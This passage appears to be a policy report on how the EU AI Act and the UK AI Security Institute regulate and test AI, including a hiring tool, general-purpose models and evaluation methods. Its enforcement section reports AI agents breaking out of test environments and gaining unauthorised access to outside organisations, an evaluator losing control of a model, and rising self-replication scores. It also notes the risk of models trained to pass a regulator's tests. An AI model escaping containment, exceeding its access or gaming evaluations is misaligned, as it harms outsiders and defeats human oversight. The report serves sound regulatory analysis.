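Software that only converts CVs into a standard format could use the exemption, because it performs a narrow procedural task. Before selling it, the provider must still write down why the software is not high-risk and enter it in the EU database. A national authority can ask for that reasoning. If the authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid them.

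### Whether companies can do this themselves

The screening tool is easy to classify because Annex III lists its use. Many business systems are harder to classify. In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in company departments such as marketing, production and human resources. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not decide on the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%.

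These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The institute picked the systems itself, so the sample does not represent the market, and the final text of Article 6 differs from the drafts it used. More recent evidence is indirect. According to the Omnibus, the original definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. The Commission also needed three sets of draft guidelines to explain classification. This evidence suggests that the uncertainty is real, but does not show how many companies would misclassify their systems.

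### Preparing the tool for sale

Most of the vendor's duties are in Articles 8 to 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The vendor has to manage risks for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor must list the harms it can foresee, test the tool against metrics chosen in advance, add safeguards, and update the list with what it learns from customers. One foreseeable harm is that the tool penalises career breaks, which the vendor could test for with pairs of CVs that differ only in a three-year gap.

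The vendor must also examine its data for bias. This can require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. They must limit access to the sensitive data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. They can rely on this permission now, without waiting for December 2027. A similar rule in Malaysia would settle the possible conflict over such data between its AI authority and a data commission.

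The results go into a technical file, which describes the tool's design, data, tests, known limits and arrangements for human oversight. The vendor must keep the file for ten years. Small companies can use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The tool must also keep logs automatically, and a recruiter must be able to disregard or reverse its ranking.

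Much of the file depends on the foreign company that makes the underlying model, and breaching the duty to agree in writing on information and access can now lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt from the duty, unless they supply general-purpose models. This may cause difficulty, because a vendor can download an open model without ever contacting its maker, who may have no interest in signing an agreement.

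### Conformity assessment and notified bodies

Before selling the tool, the vendor must show that it meets these requirements. For hiring systems, the vendor does this itself, and nobody outside the company has to read the technical file before the tool is sold. The vendor checks its quality-management system, technical file and design process against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which EU law also requires on toys and medical devices. It then registers the tool in the EU database.

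Some other systems need a conformity assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. This applies to certain biometric systems, although their providers can avoid it by following harmonised standards in full. It also applies to many products, such as medical devices, whose own laws already require outside checks. A notifying authority in each member state approves and monitors the notified bodies. It does not inspect AI systems itself, and the vendor of a hiring tool may never deal with it.

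CyberPeace contrasted Malaysia's reliance on guidance and incident reports with the EU's emphasis on checks before deployment. The difference is smaller for the screening tool, because the EU's check is a self-assessment by the vendor. The vendor knows the tool best, and Europe might not have enough qualified assessors for every hiring product, but the vendor also wants to start selling. A self-assessment is much more useful if the vendor expects an official to read it one day, which depends on national authorities having enough staff.

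### Monitoring, incidents and orders

After the sale, the vendor must collect information on how the tool performs and act on it, following a plan in the technical file. The Commission must publish a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start.

A vendor normally has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. A vendor that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first. An employer that notices a serious incident must tell the vendor immediately, and then the authority.

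These periods begin when the company becomes aware of the incident, without the extra delay that BSA's proposal for Malaysia would allow. The EU rule is still hard to apply to hiring, where an incident would usually be a breach of the law that protects fundamental rights. A gap in scores between men and women does not prove a breach by itself, and the vendor might reasonably say that only a court could decide whether there was one. An authority that wants early reports would have to explain what kind of evidence is enough.

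If the tool does not comply, the vendor must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it without waiting for an order. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, so a rejected applicant's complaint could lead to an investigation. They can examine documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* says they may see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and the documents and data were not enough. CMS considers even this excessive in most cases, since the code may be very long and change constantly. For a bias complaint, an authority would usually learn more by testing the tool with its own paired CVs.

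The authority can order the vendor to correct the tool within a set period of up to 15 working days. If the vendor ignores the order, the authority can restrict the tool or take it off the national market. It informs the other member states and the Commission, which can object within three months. The Commission decides whether the national measure was justified if anyone objects. Otherwise, the other states must take appropriate measures too, so a single authority can have a tool removed across the EU. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

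### The employer's duties

The employer, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the tool for problems and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. An applicant rejected on the basis of the tool's output can generally ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

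A public hospital or ministry would have to assess effects on fundamental rights before using AI in hiring, but a private employer usually would not, although applicants face the same risk. The Omnibus requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that works on the Act, to prepare a questionnaire for these assessments that cross-references any data-protection assessment the employer has already done.

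An employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given a general system a high-risk purpose. It then has all the duties that fall on the vendor in the main example. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by supplying documents, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access. But the Omnibus keeps an exception for a maker that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the terms of use say this, the employer could have a provider's duties and no means of meeting them. In practice, the employer should either buy a tool made for hiring or stop using the chatbot to rank candidates.

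### Who supervises the vendor

The vendor and the model company are separate businesses, so national authorities supervise the screening tool. The AI Office supervises the model. If the model company, or another firm in the same group, sold its own screening tool, the Omnibus would give the AI Office exclusive responsibility for that tool. National authorities would still supervise the employers using it. Two almost identical products could therefore have different supervisors. When a national authority suspects a fault in a tool under the AI Office, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

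Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the tool's documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it, but the Act does not let them take the tool off the market. Their access may be useful in hiring, since an equality body is likely to know more about discrimination than a telecommunications regulator does.

### How member states have organised the work

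According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, each state must have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, both independent and with enough skilled staff. Beyond this minimum, governments can choose their own arrangements.

Ireland has divided the work of applying the EU's AI rules among 15 existing bodies, which a new National AI Office was due to coordinate from August 2026. Each body knows its own field, but a vendor first has to work out which one to deal with.

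Spain created a specialised agency in 2023, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial. According to CMS, the draft Spanish law would make it responsible for enforcing most of the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for the first five areas of Annex III. Employment is the fourth area, so a complaint about the screening tool would go to the agency's AI specialists. Other regulators remain responsible for their own sectors.

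Italy gave the main role to its National Cybersecurity Agency and made the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. Financial regulators supervise AI in their field. The cybersecurity agency should be good at testing whether someone can break into a system, but it will need other skills to judge whether a ranking treats women fairly.

Malaysia's plan is closest to Spain's, with one AI authority and some sectoral leads. This arrangement seems better than the Irish model for a tool that employers in every sector use.

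Counts of authorities differ widely because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 member states had designated both market surveillance and notifying authorities. Another 12 had made partial progress, for example by publishing a draft law, and six had designated neither. All 27 had named their fundamental-rights bodies. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted bodies rather than countries. Its database, which also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, listed 72 bodies on 1 September, including 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. About two thirds of the countries spread enforcement across several regulators, and about a quarter concentrated it in one main body.

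The September database lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia as centralised, although the institute had found no formal appointments there in June, so the higher figures do not mean that most states caught up over the summer. The two sources also disagree about the Netherlands, which Cabas Arráiz calls centralised and the institute calls decentralised, with ten sectoral authorities. The institute counts Denmark as complete because of a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not yet named its supervisor. Perhaps the law does not cover all the newer duties.

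CMS counts around 2,000 market surveillance authorities, but this includes every body that enforces EU product law, such as the Greek recycling agency. CMS accepts that one regulator could not do all the work, since nobody can supervise banks without also supervising the AI they use. It still expects contradictory interpretations, at least in the first years. The European AI Board, where each member state has a representative, is supposed to reduce them.

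### National sandboxes

Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The vendor could try the tool there, including in real hiring, and use the results as evidence of compliance. If the vendor follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, but the vendor remains liable for any damage to applicants. Data-protection authorities must take part when a trial uses personal data. Malaysia has not yet settled these points.

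The AI Office may open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. The duties for hiring tools begin only four months after the August 2027 deadline, so a vendor in a country that is slow to open its sandbox may finish its trial too late to benefit much. Lithuania has already started pilots.

### Keeping the lists and standards current

The Commission must consider each year whether the list of bans and the list of high-risk uses need changes. It can add a use to the high-risk list, Annex III, without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks. The Parliament or the Council can block such a change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

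This is quicker than passing a law, but it does not cover everything. Children's emotional dependence on AI companions, which worries the Malaysian government, does not fit clearly into any of the eight areas. The EU would have to legislate to classify companions as high-risk, as it did to add the newest bans, though that can be fairly fast. The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council signed it less than eight months later. Malaysia would do better to let its Authority add whole areas, perhaps subject to a vote in the Malaysian Parliament.

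The Commission can also change the Article 6(3) exemption. It may add a new ground only if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must remove a ground if the evidence shows that removal is needed to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

Guidelines explain what the lists mean, and the Act required those on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) records that the Commission published drafts on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. Separate drafts cover general principles, products and the uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret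 the Act authoritatively. A vendor could therefore follow the guidelines and still lose in court, though an authority would find it awkward to penalise a company for relying on them.

Harmonised standards supply technical detail that the Act leaves out. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure or test method for a hiring tool. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, sometimes drawing on international ISO/IEC standards. If the vendor follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. The vendor may use another method, but must then prove that it is good enough. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can write "common specifications" with a similar effect.

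### Why the duties moved

The standards were not ready in time, and many states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, a study of national progress, found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The Omnibus gives both delays as its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The duties for the uses in Annex III moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

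Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law's publication to 24 July 2026, so companies had little more than a week between the final text and the original deadline. The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law instead starts the duties on those dates.

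#### The case for the delay

The Omnibus argues that starting the duties on time, in August 2026, would have made compliance much more expensive without good reason. The vendor would have had to invent its own tests for accuracy and bias, then perhaps repeat the work when the standards came out. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one.

Companies would also have faced uneven enforcement. An Italian vendor would have had a regulator to advise it and enforce the rules, while an Austrian competitor might not have had one. Makers of products that need a notified body could have been unable to get them assessed where no authority existed to approve such a body. Job applicants have some protection in the meantime, because data-protection and discrimination law still apply to hiring software and the Act's bans are in force.

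#### The case against it

The Commission's own page on the Act weakens that last argument. It gives hiring as an example of a decision where people may struggle to find out whether AI has treated them unfairly, and describes existing legislation as insufficient. For 16 more months, applicants will lack the notices, logs and documentation that would help them prove discrimination under the older laws.

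For some tools, the gap will last much longer, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling a single unit is enough to qualify for this exemption, so a vendor that makes its first lawful sale on 1 December 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. Only tools intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. How long other tools remain exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, most hiring tools will lose the exemption fairly soon, because model companies release new versions often. If it does not, vendors will have a good reason to rush products out in late 2027 and then leave the rest of the design unchanged.

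The delay also rewards governments that missed their deadline and penalises companies that prepared for the original date. The campaign against further weakening of the Act continues. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support enforcing the Act in full.

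By July 2026 some delay was probably unavoidable, at least for conformity assessment. Only nine states had both authorities in place a few weeks earlier, so much of the system would have existed in law but not in practice. But the EU could still have started the duties that don't depend on technical standards in 2026, such as requiring employers to tell applicants that they use a screening tool and vendors to register the tool and keep its logs. Malaysia, which has neither standards nor an authority yet, could begin with these duties and add the technical requirements when someone is ready to check compliance.

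## The European AI Office and general-purpose models

National authorities supervise the vendor of the CV-screening tool, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises the company whose model the tool uses. The EU's AI Act assigns systems to tiers mostly by use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act has separate rules for such models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that the first draft did not cover these models. Lawmakers added the rules after generative AI spread quickly.

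### Why a central office supervises models

One model can run inside thousands of products. If it helps users break into computer networks, every product built on it may have the same fault. A small vendor could hardly test for this and could not retrain the model to fix it, but the company that made the model can do both.

There is also a practical case for a single supervisor. Few people can assess the most advanced models, and 27 national authorities would compete to hire them and then put the same questions to the same companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares central supervision with EU data-protection law, which national authorities enforce. Critics have accused some of those authorities of inconsistency and of having too few resources. The drawback is that the Commission has exclusive responsibility, so if the Office is slow, no national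 authority can act against the model company in its place.

### The compute threshold

The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took at least 10^23 FLOP and it can generate content such as text, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Every provider of such a model must document it, share certain information with companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

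Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

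A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate: six operations per parameter per training token. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. Suppose the foreign company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

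6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the threshold, which the same model would cross at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The calculation is approximate, and it should count only the parameters a model uses on each token. The legal threshold covers all the computation used for training, so later rounds of training can push a model above it. A company this close to the threshold would need to rely on its own records.

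Compute is a useful measure because the developer knows the figure early. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* explains that training takes a lot of planning, including reserving computing capacity in advance. The provider should therefore notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. This means the Office can learn about a model before its training is finished.

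However, compute measures the effort put into training a model rather than the model's ability, so an efficient developer may produce a dangerous model below the threshold and a wasteful one may cross it with a mediocre model. Under the Act, the Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission must also change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware require it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, but that this could change.

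### What crossing the threshold requires

The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). These risks include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

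Unfair hiring probably does not belong under the last of these. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes, covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, and a far weaker model could also mark down applicants for career breaks. The model company therefore probably does not have to test for this fault, which leaves the testing to the vendor. If the model company withholds information it owes the vendor, the vendor can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

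### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail for the companies that sign it. Its safety chapter calls for two main documents.

The first is a safety framework, which describes how the company identifies systemic risks, how much risk it will accept, which results would trigger stronger safeguards, and who is responsible. The second is a model report, which applies the framework to one model and goes to the AI Office around the time of release. It contains the test results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. For example, the framework might name a level of hacking ability above which the company will not release a model without extra controls. The report would then show how the model did on the relevant tests and which controls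 the company added.

This resembles the risk file for a high-risk system, except that the company has much more say over what counts as acceptable. An outsider can check whether the company followed its own framework, but will find it harder to show that the framework was too lenient.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Christoph, while Meta has not. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Other providers must show that they comply by some other adequate means, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* sets out. They can also expect more requests for information. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code.

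### The Office's powers

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them began a year later. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Office can start by requesting documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a company could use those logs to learn which tests the Office runs and train its next model to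 pass them.

The next step is to request measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a provider to meet the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Office therefore seems to need a test, not just worrying documents, before it can order specific safeguards. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission requests any of these measures, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make commitments from that dialogue legally binding.

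In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health. Malaysia could copy this power to deal with dangerous systems built in good faith.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower one. If the maximum were lower for these infringements, a company with a lot to hide might prefer the smaller fine. To impose any fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

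Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. A request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Systems built on a provider's own model

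The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a screening tool. It also made the Office the only supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* lists several exceptions, including AI in products such as medical devices, certain systems from police forces and financial institutions, and systems for the administration of justice. A bank that built its own model and a credit-scoring system on top of it would normally stay with its financial regulator.

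For the systems it supervises, the Office receives reports of serious incidents and passes the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country. When the law requires an outside conformity assessment, the Commission is responsible for it but must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays. Orrick notes that the Office can inspect companies remotely or on site and recover its costs when it establishes a breach. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues.

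The arrangement saves a company from explaining one product to two supervisors. It may also require specialists in advanced models to judge whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. They will probably need help from national equality bodies.

### Staff and technical capacity

Before its enforcement powers began, the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament.

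Forty people is a small team to supervise the world's most advanced models. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two numbers may not count exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. The European Union called in the Omnibus for adequate resources and enough permanent technical experts, but gave no number.

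Outside experts make up part of the difference. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent specialists, most of them academics, who can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the model's provider or any other provider in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but could rule out some of the most experienced people, since AI companies are among the main customers for this kind of testing.

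The Office can probably examine documents and commission a few thorough evaluations, but it is much less likely to be able to test every new version of every large model. It will also need a secure place to run its tests, because an outside evaluator can lose control of a model too, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found in July 2026.

### The first test of the Office's powers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both incidents happened while the companies were testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction.

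By early September, the Commission had sent its first requests for information to selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

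On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and how far people can still monitor models. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

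Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the Commission's inquiries on the day of the Dublin speech. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), an account of the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

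On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings.

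The Office has so far acted fairly quickly, using its new powers within about five weeks, and it sought more than the companies chose to send. But it has not publicly reported an evaluation of either company's models, and a formal investigation would be only the first step toward a possible fine.

### Whether the research exemption covers testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts some research and development. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

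The companies could rely on the text of the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Recital 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also states that the Act should not apply to product-oriented research and testing before release. Lawmakers had a good reason for this, because if every failed experiment could lead to a fine, companies might run fewer risky tests or keep quiet about the results, and outsiders would learn less about what models can do.

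Article 55, however, requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Providers must also notify the Office once they know that a model will cross the threshold, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to ignore models until release.

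Neither side's argument is complete. The companies' defence is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company had used, and weaker for one already on sale, because the exemption covers only the period before release. The Commission has to explain how Article 55 can apply to a model that the Act's definition leaves out. It could argue that once a company sells a model, the company's duties also cover how it developed that model. This argument would not cover an experimental model that the company never released.

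The duties already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaching them, so OpenAI could also object to a fine for conduct before 2 August, when that power began. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company gave incomplete or misleading answers to its requests after that date, because that would be a separate infringement.

The Commission has the better argument about the purpose of the rules. A test can harm outsiders before a model is for sale, and the people at Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one. But a court may decide that the text does not cover such tests, in which case the EU would have to amend it. A narrow amendment could leave ordinary research exempt while requiring developers to contain powerful models during tests and report any escape.

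Malaysia's proposal avoids part of this problem because it would apply to systems designed or developed in the country, whether or not they are on sale, but it would not help with a test in California.

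## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its testing

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department. It studies what the most capable AI models can do and how easily people could misuse them. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The institute has tested advanced models since its founding, but it is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or keep a model off the market. It also cannot legally demand access to a general-purpose model, as the European AI Office can, though that office has only begun to use its powers.

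In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. They also credit the institute with attracting strong technical staff to government at lower pay than private companies offer. Malaysia is planning its own institute and could learn a good deal from the British one, including from its mistakes.

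### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model, which runs only on the developer's computers. The developer has to give the institute access before release if the results are to affect the release. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The institute can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, because anyone can download the weights.

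The staff then choose a risk domain. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists six, none of which is hiring: cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society.

Next, they design tasks. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer can mark. The most elaborate are agent tasks, in which a model works for hours in a realistic setting such as a cyber range, a simulated company network that it tries to break into. Some studies need human volunteers. For instance, the institute can measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities by comparing volunteers who use the model with those who have only the internet.

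The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a task when given only a question may succeed with a web browser, somewhere to keep notes and more computing time. On one public test of software engineering in late 2024, the best supporting software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In 2026 the institute found that raising the cap on computing also changed how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. A low score can therefore result solely from giving the model too few tools or too little computing time, and the institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

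A computer program can score short answers, while long ones may go to another model, which grades them against a written scale. A tested model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the institute normally runs each task ten times. Ten runs give only a rough success rate. If a model succeeds in four attempts out of ten, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 10), or about 15 percentage points. Averages over many tasks are more reliable.

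The institute's test results inform policy decisions, reach national security agencies and help companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The law sets no pass mark, and the company decides whether to release a model even if the institute considers it too dangerous.

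### Inspect

In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use and modify. Inspect handles the parts that most tests have in common. It can send prompts to a model, let the model use tools, continue a conversation over several turns and have a second model grade the answers. The tester supplies the tasks and the scoring rule, and can run the same test on several models.

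The institute has since added to Inspect. Inspect Evals, from November 2024, contains dozens of ready-made tests. A sandboxing toolkit from August 2025 helps isolate AI agents during a test. A sandbox here is a sealed-off computer environment, not a regulatory sandbox. Inspect Scout helps testers search transcripts of an agent's actions.

An authority with a small budget could save months by starting from Inspect. The paired-CV test for bias would be simple to run with it. But the authority would still need people who know which tasks are worth setting, and access to unreleased models. Published tests also become less useful when developers train on them. The institute keeps its main chemistry and biology questions private, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

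### Who would deal with the CV-screening tool

The institute would not test the screening tool, because its work concerns national security and public safety. It might test the foreign company's model for hacking ability, but the result would not show how the tool ranks applicants.

The government leaves existing regulators to oversee uses of AI and does not specify in its factsheet which of them handles hiring. Under existing law, two are the obvious candidates. The data-protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, could examine how the vendor and the employer use applicants' data, including for automatic rejections. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, which could apply if the penalty for career breaks put women at a particular disadvantage. A rejected applicant could also take the employer to an employment tribunal. No British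 body would put the tool in a risk tier, and the vendor would not need a conformity assessment to sell it in Britain.

A careful employer could pay a private firm to check the tool. The government calls such checks "assurance", and in 2025 it published a roadmap for making them more trustworthy. It includes a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, a description of the skills they need and an £11 million fund for new methods. This should help employers who want a competent assessor, but other employers can still skip the check.

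### What the tests have found

The Trends Report is the institute's first public overview of two years of tests and covers more than 30 systems. Its main finding is that models improved quickly in every domain the institute tested.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
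| Simplified tasks on copying itself to other computers | 5%, 2023 | 60% |

In biology, the institute compared models with people who have doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 38% on a set of difficult open-ended questions, and by 2025 the best models scored roughly 61%. In a separate study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for a demanding laboratory procedure. The odds of producing a workable version were 4.7 times as high for those who used a model as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This study is stronger evidence of risk than the question set because it measures what people can do with a model's help, although writing workable instructions is easier than carrying them out.

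For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

These figures are a year old, and some are badly out of date. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the institute wrote that it was doubling "every few months", and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

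#### The lag of open-weight models

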